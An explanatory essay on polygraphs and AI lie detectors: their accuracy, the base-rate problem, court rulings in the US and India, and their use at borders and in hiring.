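# Should AI lie detection be used on people in courts, hiring and diplomacy?

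## How lie detectors work and how often they are right

An AI lie detector is a program trained on examples of true and false statements to judge from a person's body, brain, face, voice or words whether that person is lying. Its predecessor, the polygraph, records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and sweating while a person answers questions, and a human examiner reads the charts and decides. Developers have built AI lie detectors intended for police interviews, insurance claims and border control, and some people hope that a reliable version could one day let rival states trust each other's promises. Many deception researchers doubt that the programs work well enough for any of these uses, and civil libertarians object to some uses even of a reliable detector.

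A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. A witness who sincerely identifies the wrong man is not lying and should pass a lie detector test. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore show only what a person believes, which may differ from what happened.

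### What the tools read

The polygraph measures bodily reactions, on the theory that a liar feels fear or works harder mentally, which quickens the pulse, changes the breathing and moistens the skin. Eye trackers measure the direction of the gaze and the width of the pupil. These reactions are real, but none of them is specific to lying. An honest person who fears that nobody will believe them sweats too. The psychologist David Lykken spent much of his career arguing that, as the Federation of American Scientists summarised it in a 2006 obituary, no set of bodily responses corresponds uniquely to deception. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) also found evidence that honest members of stigmatised groups, and honest people whom others already think guilty, may react the way examiners expect liars to react.

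Some lie detection methods measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain while the person is in a scanner. The Center for Inquiry (2005), an American sceptics' organisation, published a hopeful assessment of some brain measures, arguing that the responses are so fast and automatic that people would find them hard to manipulate. So far, that hope has mostly not been fulfilled. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) lists brain imaging, along with the polygraph and facial analysis, among techniques that have often given mixed or middling results.

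Cameras and microphones pick up blinks, glances, brief facial expressions, pitch and tremor. Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman's idea of "leakage", that a liar's real feelings show in the face before the liar can suppress them. According to a 2025 survey that Markowitz and Levine cite, deception researchers now consider leakage a poor guide to lying (whether faces reliably reveal emotions at all is also disputed). Voice stress analysis looks for strain in the voice. In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, called it useless. *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) quotes the panel's aside that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would cost far less and could still persuade people that it was a working lie detector.

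The remaining cues are in what people say. Honest accounts tend to contain more detail, more complications and more checkable facts, and the surveyed researchers rated detail as the best-supported cue. But the differences are small and easy for a reader to miss, which is one reason to use a program that can count thousands of features at once.

### Two ways of asking

In a polygraph test, the design of the questions matters more than the instrument. Aldert Vrij and Don Grubin agree on this, though they take opposite sides in *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Vrij is a psychologist who studies deception, and Grubin is a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain.

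Many examiners use the comparison question test. In a murder case, the examiner asks the relevant question, "Did you kill her?", which alarms guilty and innocent people alike. So the examiner also asks a comparison question, such as "Have you ever hurt anyone?" Most people have, but the examiner has led them to think that admitting it would make them the prime suspect, so they are expected to lie and answer no. The score is the difference between the person's reactions to the two questions. People fail if they react more to the relevant question and pass if they react more to the comparison question, on the theory that an innocent person worries most about the question they are lying about.

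The test depends on that guess about what worries innocent people. An innocent person who expects to go to prison for a murder may well react more to the question about the murder. The examiner's opinion also affects the result. Vrij points to research in which examiners who believed a person guilty put more stress on the relevant questions, which makes a fail more likely. The British Psychological Society has objected that the method requires lying to the person being tested. Grubin replies that the comparison question test has a theory behind it and that critics misdescribe it. Grubin says the instrument records the mental work and personal memories that a question prompts, not a "lie response".

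Lykken devised the main alternative, the concealed information test, in the 1950s. The examiner asks about a detail that the culprit would know and an innocent suspect would not, such as where the body lay, and offers six possible answers: living room, bathroom, garden, hallway, kitchen, beside the pool. The six answers seem much alike to an innocent suspect, whose strongest reaction has a 1 in 6 chance of falling on the right one. The culprit knows the right answer, and people react involuntarily to what they recognise. With two such questions, an innocent suspect's chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer both times is 1 in 36, and with three questions the chance of doing so every time is 1 in 216.

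Researchers trust this test more because they can calculate its false positive rate (the share of honest people it labels liars) with simple arithmetic, without a theory of fear. A terrified innocent person is about equally terrified by all six answers. But the test has few uses. Investigators must know details of the crime that the newspapers haven't printed, and a passer-by who found the body would recognise the right answers too. The test doesn't help with screening, which means testing many people when no particular act is under investigation, because there are no details of an act to recognise.

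### Training a detector

An AI lie detector replaces the examiner's scoring rule with one that a program derives from examples. Loconte and colleagues describe the usual steps for programs that analyze text. Researchers collect statements and label them truthful or deceptive. They convert each statement into numbers, for instance by counting kinds of words. They then fit a model that predicts the labels from the numbers, and test it on statements they held back. Detectors that analyze faces or voices follow the same steps with different measurements.

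The labels are the weak point, because a program can learn only the distinction they mark. Its makers therefore need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. The two main ways to get it both have drawbacks.

One way to collect known examples of lying is to tell volunteers when to lie. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting Deception* describes how Wasiq Khan's team at Liverpool John Moores University filmed 100 volunteers answering an avatar's questions about what they had packed in a suitcase. The team told half of them to lie. Software extracted 36 movements of the face and eyes from the video, and the team trained models on 80 interviews and tested them on the other 20, where they were 72% to 78% accurate. The labels are about as reliable as such labels can be, because the team knew who had been told to lie. But the volunteers faced no consequences for lying, and Khan concedes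 that they may not show the signs that a frightened smuggler would. The 20 test interviews also came from the same role-play as the training interviews, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would detect other lies.

The other way is to find real lies and infer the labels. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used collection of courtroom video, which has 121 clips of 56 defendants and witnesses, averaging 28 seconds each. Its makers labeled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful based on whether the case ended in a guilty verdict, a not-guilty verdict or an exoneration. The stakes in these cases were high, but an innocent defendant who told the truth and was convicted is labeled a liar. A program trained on these clips therefore learns to reproduce the courts' decisions, including the wrong ones.

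Most studies of programs that detect lies from language use statements that can't be fully verified as true or false. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this research and found that only 12% used fully verifiable statements. Another 38% told participants to lie or be honest and assumed they complied. About a quarter inferred which statements were lies from verdicts, the impressions of human raters or similar proxies. The most popular dataset, used in a quarter of the reports, combines genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. A program can score well on it by distinguishing travellers from crowdworkers, without learning anything about lying.

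### How often people, polygraphs and programs are right

Without any aid, people distinguish lies from truth with only about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis. Police officers and other professionals are not reliably better at it than other people.

The standard reference on polygraph accuracy is still the National Research Council's 2003 review. The council found 52 usable laboratory data sets, covering 3,099 examinations, but only seven from the field, covering 582. It scored each data set by the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. Concealed information tests scored slightly higher than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but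 the difference was not statistically significant, so the preference for concealed information tests rests more on their logic than on their scores.

Grubin says the review found that tests about a single issue were 80 to 90% accurate, and that nothing since has beaten it. Grubin seems to treat the index as a percentage of right answers, which the Council expressly warned against, and doesn't mention how widely results varied. Among studies in which about 10% of honest people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

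The Council thought that even its own accuracy figures were probably too high. In field studies the examiner often knows the evidence beforehand, and researchers often check the result against a confession that the test helped to produce. When a liar fails, is interrogated and confesses, the study counts the test as correct, but a liar who passes may never enter the study. Examiners who rely on confessions for feedback are also unlikely to learn of their mistakes. According to Lykken, in an account retold by the Center for Inquiry, one examiner told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that nobody had ever shown him to be mistaken in more than 20,000 tests. The Council concluded that tests about a specific incident work "well above chance, though well below perfection" on people who have not learned countermeasures. It expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vague and people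 may not be sure what an honest answer would be.

Grubin's better argument concerns disclosure more than accuracy. In British probation areas that used the polygraph on sex offenders, officers learned roughly five times as many new facts relevant to managing the offenders as officers in areas that did not. Vrij accepts that disclosures rise, but he says that whichever interview comes last will turn up something new, that good interviewing does so without a machine, and that re-offending does not fall. The National Research Council similarly argued that the benefit for admissions and deterrence comes from people's belief in the test, whatever its accuracy. By that reasoning, JASON's cardboard box would have the same benefit if people believed in it.

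Programs that analyze text detect lies clearly better than unaided people, at least in studies. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 models and found 74.4% accuracy for an even mix of truths and lies. That is close to the roughly 70% that trained people reach by coding statements by hand, and two decades of newer techniques have barely improved it. Only 24% of the models were tested on data from an independent source. Their accuracy fell by about five percentage points on average, and in some studies a detector that worked on one topic, such as opinions, dropped to chance on another, such as intentions. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) includes a harder test, a German collection in which the deceptive texts contradict their writers' beliefs. Every model scored below a random baseline on the held-out texts.

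Video detectors also become less accurate on material unlike their training data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *DecepGPT* that their system was 73% accurate on clips from a British comedy game show after training on other clips from that show, but 63% accurate after training only on two laboratory collections. They also assembled clips from four national versions of *To Tell the Truth*, in which two impostors and one genuine person all claim the same identity. On these clips, the system averaged 63% within a country and 58% across countries. Because two out of three contestants in the clips were lying, a program that always answered "liar" would have scored 67%.

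Any accuracy figure is worth checking, because a program can score above 50% by mostly giving one answer. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran a contest to see which video lie detectors also work on unfamiliar clips. The winning team reached a respectable 71%. The second and third teams reached about 57%, but they scored only 8 and 11 out of 100 on a second measure, which falls towards zero when a program identifies almost none of the lies or almost none of the truths. Their programs seem to have given nearly every clip the same answer.

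General-purpose language models need no special training to produce a verdict on whether someone is lying, which makes them the easiest lie detectors to misuse. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old, on recordings of people in twelve studies. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of these studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, calling the other 80.5% lies. When the researchers used a realistic mix, in which most people were honest, accuracy in one set of interviews fell to 15.9%.

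Newer models are less inclined than earlier ones to judge statements false, but they are not much better at detecting lies. In 2026 Markowitz and Levine gave 700 written statements from five collections to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In each run they told the model to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs they also supplied passages from the research literature. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, the same rate as people, and the passages made no difference. Answering "true" every time would have scored 59%, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. The choice of theory changed how often the models judged statements to be lies but had little effect on how well they told lies from truths. Under one theory they recognised 89% of truths and 13% of lies; under another, 39% of truths and 78% of lies.

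A few scores are higher. Markowitz and Levine mention a 2025 experiment in which language models came near 80% on the courtroom clips, but in their own test, transcripts from the same collection gave something nearer 60%. The earlier experiment supplied labelled examples in some runs, which may account for part of the gap. Some of the trials are also famous, so the verdicts may have been in the models' training data. Results from other material are no more encouraging. Models working from text averaged 44% at detecting lies in the strategic deception games of *MISID* (2026), and *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose video models as still limited at the task. None of these results cover the strongest models now on sale, which might do better. But even a stronger model needs signs of lying in the statement itself, and the modest scores of specialised detectors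 suggest that there are often few.

### Why the share of liars matters

An employer or a judge wants to know how likely it is that a person who failed the test is lying. This depends on the base rate (the share of people tested who are lying) as well as on the test's accuracy. In the standard example, from the 2003 review, an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports (an accuracy index of 0.90). If the agency sets the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees also fail, so only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies.

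In general, let *h* be the share of liars who fail, *f* the share of honest people who fail, and *b* the base rate. Then:

chance that a person who fails is lying = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *h* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, so the answer is 0.5%. If half of those tested are lying, *b* is 0.5, and the same error rates give 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.08), or 83%.

| Liars among those tested | Chance that a person who fails is lying | Chance that a person who passes is lying |
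| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 19% |

If the agency raised the threshold for failing, as in the review's stricter version, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The test would classify more than 99.5% of people correctly, though passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing spies also does harm. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames spied for years without the polygraph exposing him, and Lykken argued that passing the test had shielded such people from ordinary suspicion. Doctors screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they have a better test for people who test positive. The Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up, only a full investigation of each of the 1,606 people who fail at the lower threshold.

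A fail on this test multiplies the odds that someone is lying by *h*/*f*, which is 5, whatever the odds were before. For Gemini 1.5 Flash in the study above, the multiplier is 85.8/80.5, or about 1.07, so its verdict of "lying" barely changed the odds, whatever the base rate. A multiplier of 5 is useful when the odds are already near even, as they may be when detectives have narrowed a case to a few suspects. But nobody knows the base rate in a real inquiry, and the 83% holds only for someone who already believes, on other grounds, that the suspect is as likely to be lying as not.

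## Lie detection as evidence in court

The base rate problem is less severe in criminal trials, because other evidence has usually narrowed the suspects to one defendant before anyone proposes a lie detector test. American courts have still refused most such evidence for a century, and India's Supreme Court has forbidden the police to test people without their consent. A more accurate detector could resolve the judges' objections about reliability, but not their objections to compulsion, which may be wrong even if the test works.

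### A century of American rulings

James Frye, tried for murder in Washington in 1922, wanted to show the jury that he had passed a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1923. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) summarised the appeals court's ruling as requiring scientific evidence to be generally accepted among the relevant experts. Almost all American courts excluded polygraph results on that basis until the 1990s.

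In *Daubert* (1993), which concerned expert evidence generally, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine reliability themselves. They now ask whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. Because neither Congress nor the federal rules of evidence had dealt specifically with polygraphs, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Polygraphs* noted, the change reopened the question of whether to admit them. Some federal appeals courts dropped their automatic bans and left the decision to trial judges. At least one kept its ban, as did most states. Only New Mexico generally admitted polygraph evidence even when one side objected.

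The Supreme Court's polygraph case came from the military. Edward Scheffer, an airman, was working as an informant on drug investigations when his supervisors asked him for a urine sample. Before the result came back, he took a polygraph test, and the Air Force's examiner saw no deception when he denied using drugs. The urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken the drug, and he asked to present the polygraph result. The judge refused because Military Rule of Evidence 707 bans all polygraph evidence, including any mention that someone took or declined a test. The court-martial convicted him.

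The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. All eight justices in the majority accepted that experts disagreed so widely about the polygraph that a government could reasonably exclude it. Only four of them, Thomas and three colleagues, also argued that polygraph evidence intrudes on the jury's role. They reasoned that a fingerprint expert tells jurors something they could not work out themselves, while a polygraph examiner only adds another opinion about whether a witness is truthful. Jurors might defer to that opinion because it looks scientific. The four also feared that disputes about the examiner's questions and training would slow trials down.

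Five of the nine justices disagreed with the argument that lie detection usurps the jury's role. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three others refused to join it because they thought it demeaned jurors, and Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, also rejected it. The court upheld the ban because of the state of the science, though Kennedy doubted that a total ban was wise.

Stevens compared the polygraph with evidence that courts already admit. He cited an experiment with 80 volunteers in groups of four, with one member of each group playing the culprit. Excluding inconclusive results, the polygraph examiner identified the culprit in 95% of cases and an eyewitness in 64%. The examiner's task was easier than a real one, since one of four people had to be guilty. But Stevens was right that courts admit eyewitnesses despite their errors, and trust cross-examination to expose those errors.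 He also noted that the Defense Department had run more than 400,000 polygraph tests since 1981. Thomas answered that the government mostly used them to screen personnel, where mistakes do less harm than in a criminal trial. He was right about the stakes, but that doesn't explain why the government trusts the polygraph in screening, where its accuracy is probably lowest.

### A failed test in front of a jury

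Most American courts admit polygraph results only if both sides consent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). Consent is not a sufficient safeguard, because people agree to a test before they know the result, and innocent people have the most reason to agree.

In October 2006, police in Elizabeth, New Jersey, accused Emmanuel Mervilus of robbing a man at knifepoint. The victim had identified him from a distance. Mervilus offered to take a polygraph test to clear himself. His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught when he took it. He failed, asked to take the test again, and was refused. At his trial, the lieutenant who had tested him called the polygraph a reliable "truth indicator" and said he had never known anyone to show signs of deception and turn out to be truthful. The jury convicted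 Mervilus, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

This case is an example of the danger Thomas described, though one case can't show how often it happens. The lieutenant's testimony was largely to blame. Like the Minnesota examiner who claimed 20,000 tests without a known mistake, he had little chance of learning about his errors. Jurors who had heard realistic error rates might have given the result less weight.

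### The brain scan that failed in court

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies arranged psychiatric care for nursing home patients, stood trial for overbilling public health insurance. He said he had billed in good faith, and to support this defence his lawyer approached Steven Laken, head of Cephos, which sold lie detection by fMRI. Laken scanned Semrau twice on one day in December 2009 and concluded that Semrau was not deceptive about the billing codes at the centre of the case but was deceptive about a different set of charges. Because Semrau had complained of fatigue, Laken scanned him again on those charges in January, with shorter questions, and found him not deceptive. In his report, Laken called a finding of this kind "100% accurate".

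The trial court excluded the scans, and in 2012 a federal appeals court agreed in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Judge Jane Stranch's opinion treated fMRI lie detection as a question that no American court had decided. Laken's method did well on part of the *Daubert* test, since researchers had tested it in laboratories and published the results in peer-reviewed journals. He reported accuracy of 86% to 97%, with 71% in one later study. But the volunteers had pretended to steal a ring or a watch, usually with a small payment promised if they got away with the lie. Nobody knew the error rate for a man facing prison over billing decisions made years earlier. The volunteers were also aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63.

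The third scan did the most damage. Laken explained away its "deceptive" result by saying that the method had "a huge false positive problem". In one 2009 study, it had recognised only 6% of honest people as honest. As Stranch observed, Laken's reasoning would justify retesting anyone until they passed. If a test passes one liar in five and repeated results are independent, a liar who takes it three times has about an even chance of passing at least once.

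The court also had reasons to exclude the scans that did not depend on their error rate. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so Semrau risked nothing by taking them, because his lawyer could have withheld a failed result. Laken conceded that the scans showed only whether Semrau's answers were truthful overall, and that he could have lied on some of the important questions. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the rest, which Stranch thought consistent with an overall finding of honesty. Laken also accepted that a scan shows what a person believes during the scan, but the fraud charge depended on what Semrau had believed when he sent the bills.

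Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision correct given what was known at the time. The judges did not rule out reaching a different answer later. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging To Prove that A Witness is ...* quotes a passage in which the judges imagined a future judge agreeing with Laken, who had testified that he would choose the fMRI scan "over a jury any day".

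An AI lie detector offered in a federal court would raise the same questions. Its makers would need an error rate for people like the defendant in similar circumstances, but most of their evidence comes from role-play and online volunteers. A party might also offer the program's output without an expert to cross-examine, a problem that Laken's scans did not raise. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 (unrelated to the military rule with the same number), which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

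### India's brain tests

The American cases mostly concern tests that defendants wanted. In India, the police wanted the tests, and many suspects did not.

Indian forensic laboratories adopted the Brain Electrical Activation Profile (BEAP), an EEG test related to the concealed information test. It measures the P300, a brain response to words, sounds or pictures that a person recognises as significant. Like the concealed information test, it can't tell a culprit from a bystander who saw the crime.

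A newer method, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), supposedly solves this problem. Its inventor, the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan, claimed it could distinguish remembering an act one has performed from merely knowing about it. The suspect sits silently, wearing electrodes, and listens to first-person statements about the crime. In 2008 a judge in Pune convicted a business student of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, relying partly on a BEOS test as showing that she had "experiential knowledge" of the poisoning. If the claim were true, BEOS would be far more useful than any other test described here, because it would show what a suspect had done. But a person can imagine an act vividly, or hear it described repeatedly under interrogation, and a convincing test would have to rule out both.

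Two years later, in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court decided a group of appeals about the compulsory use of the polygraph, BEAP and narcoanalysis. In narcoanalysis, an examiner injects a drug such as sodium pentothal to lower a suspect's inhibitions. Chief Justice K.G. Balakrishnan held that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three.

The harder part of the case was self-incrimination. India's constitution protects accused people from having to be witnesses against themselves, but the police may take their fingerprints and blood by force because those are physical evidence. The court had described testimony in a 1961 precedent as knowledge that a person conveys in speech or writing. The state's lawyers argued that the protection didn't apply to brain tests, since a suspect can take one without speaking. Balakrishnan answered that people can also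 convey knowledge by nodding or pointing, and that the important fact was that the examiner obtained knowledge from the suspect's mind that investigators could not otherwise have had. A forced test therefore removed the choice between speaking and staying silent, even if the suspect said nothing.

That protection covers suspects and witnesses questioned in a criminal investigation as well as the accused. It does not cover forced tests that lead to something other than a criminal charge, such as police surveillance or harassment, so the court banned those under the constitutional guarantee of personal liberty. It also ruled out compulsory tests on victims, including victims of sexual offences, whom a government laboratory manual had listed as suitable for polygraph testing. Balakrishnan reasoned that the law lets the police interfere with a person's body through arrest and search, but no statute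 lets them forcibly interfere with a person's mental processes. Forced testing also undermines the right to a fair trial, because a lawyer's advice is little use to a client who can't control what the test reveals.

The government argued that the tests could prevent terrorist attacks and would be gentler than the beatings that some police officers used. The court replied that the tests take time and skill, so they suit emergencies poorly, and that police beatings do not justify another form of abuse. It also doubted that the police would save the tests for serious crimes, because in the cases before it they had used them regardless of the offence.

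Voluntary testing remains legal in India. The suspect must have access to a lawyer and give consent before a magistrate, and an independent body such as a hospital must carry out the test. The result itself cannot be used as evidence, because the person does not consciously control the responses. But if the test leads the police to a weapon or a body, prosecutors may use that discovery.

Some Indian courts have been slow to follow the ruling. In a case from Gujarat, a High Court considering bail ordered lie detector, brain mapping and narcoanalysis tests, and the Supreme Court rebuked it. Then, in 2023, while hearing a husband's request for bail, the Patna High Court accepted a police officer's plan to give narcoanalysis to everyone accused over his wife's disappearance. Pachauri (2025), in *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, asks how the High Court could have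 justified this, given the Supreme Court's rulings.

The Supreme Court set the Patna order aside in June 2025. Justice Sanjay Karol (2025), in *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar*, wrote that modern methods of investigation cannot infringe constitutional rights, and that a voluntary test, or information found through it, cannot be the sole basis of a conviction. The Rajasthan High Court had allowed accused people to claim narcoanalysis as part of their right to present a defence. Karol narrowed this ruling. Accused people may ask for the test when it is their turn to present evidence, but the judge may refuse after considering whether the consent is free and the safeguards adequate.

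### If the test were reliable

A more accurate detector would weaken most of the American objections but strengthen the Indian objection to compulsion. If the police could force a suspect to take a reliable test, they could learn what the suspect knows instead of guessing, and the right to silence would protect very little. The US Supreme Court recognized this problem in a 1966 case about blood samples, remarking that forcing someone to take a lie detector test would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment", which protects Americans from having to testify against themselves.

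Supporters of compulsory testing could reply that the right to silence exists partly to prevent false confessions, which an accurate and painless test would not produce. This reply has some force, because Balakrishnan gave two purposes for the right, that statements be reliable and that they be voluntary, and a perfect detector would serve the first. The case against compulsion would then rest on voluntariness and on the belief that the state should not search a person's mind even when the search would succeed. Better technology can't settle that. People who accept compulsory DNA samples may accept compulsory lie detection too, but a DNA sample doesn't reveal what a person thinks or remembers, and an examiner could use a lie detector to ask about politics or religion as well as a murder.

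The best argument for admitting lie detection is that it could help defendants who want it. Terry Harrington, convicted of murder in Iowa in 1978, later took a brain test that reportedly found no memory of the killing. Iowa's Supreme Court granted him relief in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports about another suspect, not because of the test. A prisoner without such reports might have only the test to offer. Without a lie detector, jurors must judge for themselves who is lying, and unaided people tell lies from truth only slightly better than chance. Jurors also have the rest of the evidence and needn't rely on a witness's manner, but they may have little else when a case comes down to one person's word against another's.

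Even a mediocre test could matter to such a defendant, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The polygraph in the earlier example fails 80% of liars and 16% of honest people. Jurors who were 95% sure that a defendant was lying should be only about 82% sure after learning that the defendant passed, and that might be enough doubt to acquit. Guilty defendants would benefit too, since one liar in five passes. The calculation assumes that the jury hears about every test the defendant took, which is why Semrau's private scans were such weak evidence. A court that wanted to admit passes could require notice to the prosecution, a neutral examiner and disclosure of every result.

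This argument supports letting defendants offer a test but doesn't give the police a right to demand one. The two are hard to separate in practice, though, because once innocent defendants commonly offer tests, jurors may wonder about a defendant who doesn't. A rule against mentioning refusals, like the military's, would help only if jurors didn't notice that no test was mentioned. Pressure can also begin in the police station, where, as Balakrishnan warned, officers may obtain consent with threats or a promise of early release.

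## Lie detection in hiring and at borders

Unlike defendants in court, job applicants and travellers usually have no lawyer and no judge to decide whether a lie detector result may be used. Employers and border agencies also test people without any particular reason to suspect them, so most of those who fail may be honest even if the test is fairly accurate. MIT Technology Review argued in 2020 that the most immediate danger from AI lie detectors came from private companies, which are not accountable to voters or bound by the rules of evidence.

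### Animated border guards

The European Union gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project meant to speed up land border crossings. Travellers would sit at a webcam at home and answer questions from an animated border guard matched to their gender, ethnicity and language, according to Popular Science's *Here's how an AI lie detector can tell when you're fibbing*. Software would look for signs of lying in their faces, and officers at the border would check suspicious travellers more closely. The project tried the system on volunteers in Greece, Hungary and Latvia.

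The lie detector came from Silent Talker, a system that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University began developing in the early 2000s. It tracks about 40 features of the face and posture, such as blinking speed and head angle, and looks for combinations that the liars in its training data shared. Jim O'Shea, who runs its development, told MIT Technology Review that the team had no working model of why those combinations indicate lying and didn't need one.

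The published evidence for Silent Talker is thin. In a 2006 study of interviews about a staged theft, filmed in constant lighting, it was at most 80% accurate. Janet Rothwell, who built that version, said it failed completely when people wore glasses. The team's 2018 paper reported about 75% accuracy on 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no black or Hispanic participants. The company replied that its experiments had covered hundreds of people in total, though some of the results were commercial and confidential. Those confidential results are a poor basis for questioning travellers because nobody outside the company can check them.

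Trials on volunteers can show how often honest travellers fail, but not how many smugglers the system would catch, because volunteers are seldom smuggling anything. In 2019, for example, the journalist Ludovica Jona tried the system at the Hungarian border. It classed four of Jona's 16 answers as false, but Jona says they were all true.

The European Commission at first promoted iBorderCtrl as a "success story", but after politicians and activists objected, a spokesperson described it as purely a research project. Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner who later sat in the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that held the project's documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had been wrong to withhold general ethical and legal assessments, but that it could keep details of the technology secret to protect the developers' commercial interests. Breyer appealed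 to get the rest, and the EU's highest court dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

AVATAR, a system from the University of Arizona, uses a virtual border guard to question travellers at a kiosk. Border services and airports have tested it, according to HSToday's *AI Lie Detector Developed for Airport Security*. The kiosk analyzes facial expressions, body language and voice, and gives each person a credibility score. Discern Science, which the researchers founded to sell AVATAR, claims about 85% accuracy, but as of 2020 no independent researchers had replicated that result. Judee Burgoon, one of AVATAR's researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit" and only offer assessments. However, the company said on its website that its algorithms were scientifically proven to detect deception better than any alternative.

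Burgoon's modest description also supports the best argument for using these systems, because a tool used only to choose whom officers question further can be useful despite many errors. Suppose 1 traveller in 1,000 is smuggling, and the system flags 75% of smugglers and 25% of honest travellers. Only about 1 in 330 flagged travellers is a smuggler, but an officer who can search only some travellers would still find smugglers about three times as often by picking from the flagged group as by picking at random.

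That gain depends on the test being as accurate at a border as it was in the laboratory, and smugglers could easily rehearse for a test they take at home. Officers can probably already do better than random by looking at documents and travel history. Leonard Saxe, a social psychologist and longtime critic of the polygraph, told The Intercept that people at a border are anxious about being refused entry or imprisoned, whether or not they are lying. A false positive may mean ten minutes of extra questions for a tourist, but it may lead an official to stop believing an asylum seeker's account.

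### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, films people's eyes with infrared cameras while they answer questions on a screen. It measures the pupils and eye movements for signs of mental effort, on the theory that lying is harder than telling the truth. But Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University who studies lie detection, told The Intercept that if someone asks what you were doing exactly a year ago, inventing an answer is probably easier than remembering.

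Converus cites studies with up to 150 people in which EyeDetect was about 85% accurate. It claims 90% accuracy for EyeDetect+, which adds traditional polygraph measures such as heart rate. The company says it has trained its algorithm on hundreds of thousands of interviews, but those help only if somebody knows which interviewees were lying. Charles Honts, a psychologist on Converus's own advisory board, said in 2020 that most of the data came from one laboratory and that he would not use the test in the field until others had replicated the results.

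Russ Warner of Converus later answered that the company had compared more than 300 laboratory and field subjects and found no significant difference in how their eyes changed. This is some evidence that the measurements carry over to real interviews, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are as accurate there, because an honest applicant who is afraid of losing a job may react like a volunteer who is lying.

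The US National Center for Credibility Assessment, which trains federal polygraph examiners, evaluated EyeDetect with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a budget document, the center's parent agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2023), reported "sub-par performance" for the second year running. The document gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how far EyeDetect fell short. Still, the tests were independent, so they count for more than the vendor's own studies.

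The center planned to continue with EyeDetect by testing a different version of the questioning, running a second trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency, trying questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border, and having Oak Ridge build a scoring algorithm that the government would control. Congress had added $3 million for this work in each of 2022 and 2023. By the 2026 budget the project had no new funding, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The article also found that neither of the main directives on security clearances authorises officials to use eye data as evidence. The agency said it had been evaluating such systems because Congress required it to, and would report the results to decision makers. Converus has lobbied to change the federal rules, which Warner says allow only the polygraph.

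Police departments in Salt Lake City and in Columbus, Georgia, have used EyeDetect to screen job applicants. Converus has said that McDonald's, FedEx, IHOP and two hotel chains used it in Panama and Guatemala, in ways that would have been illegal in the United States.

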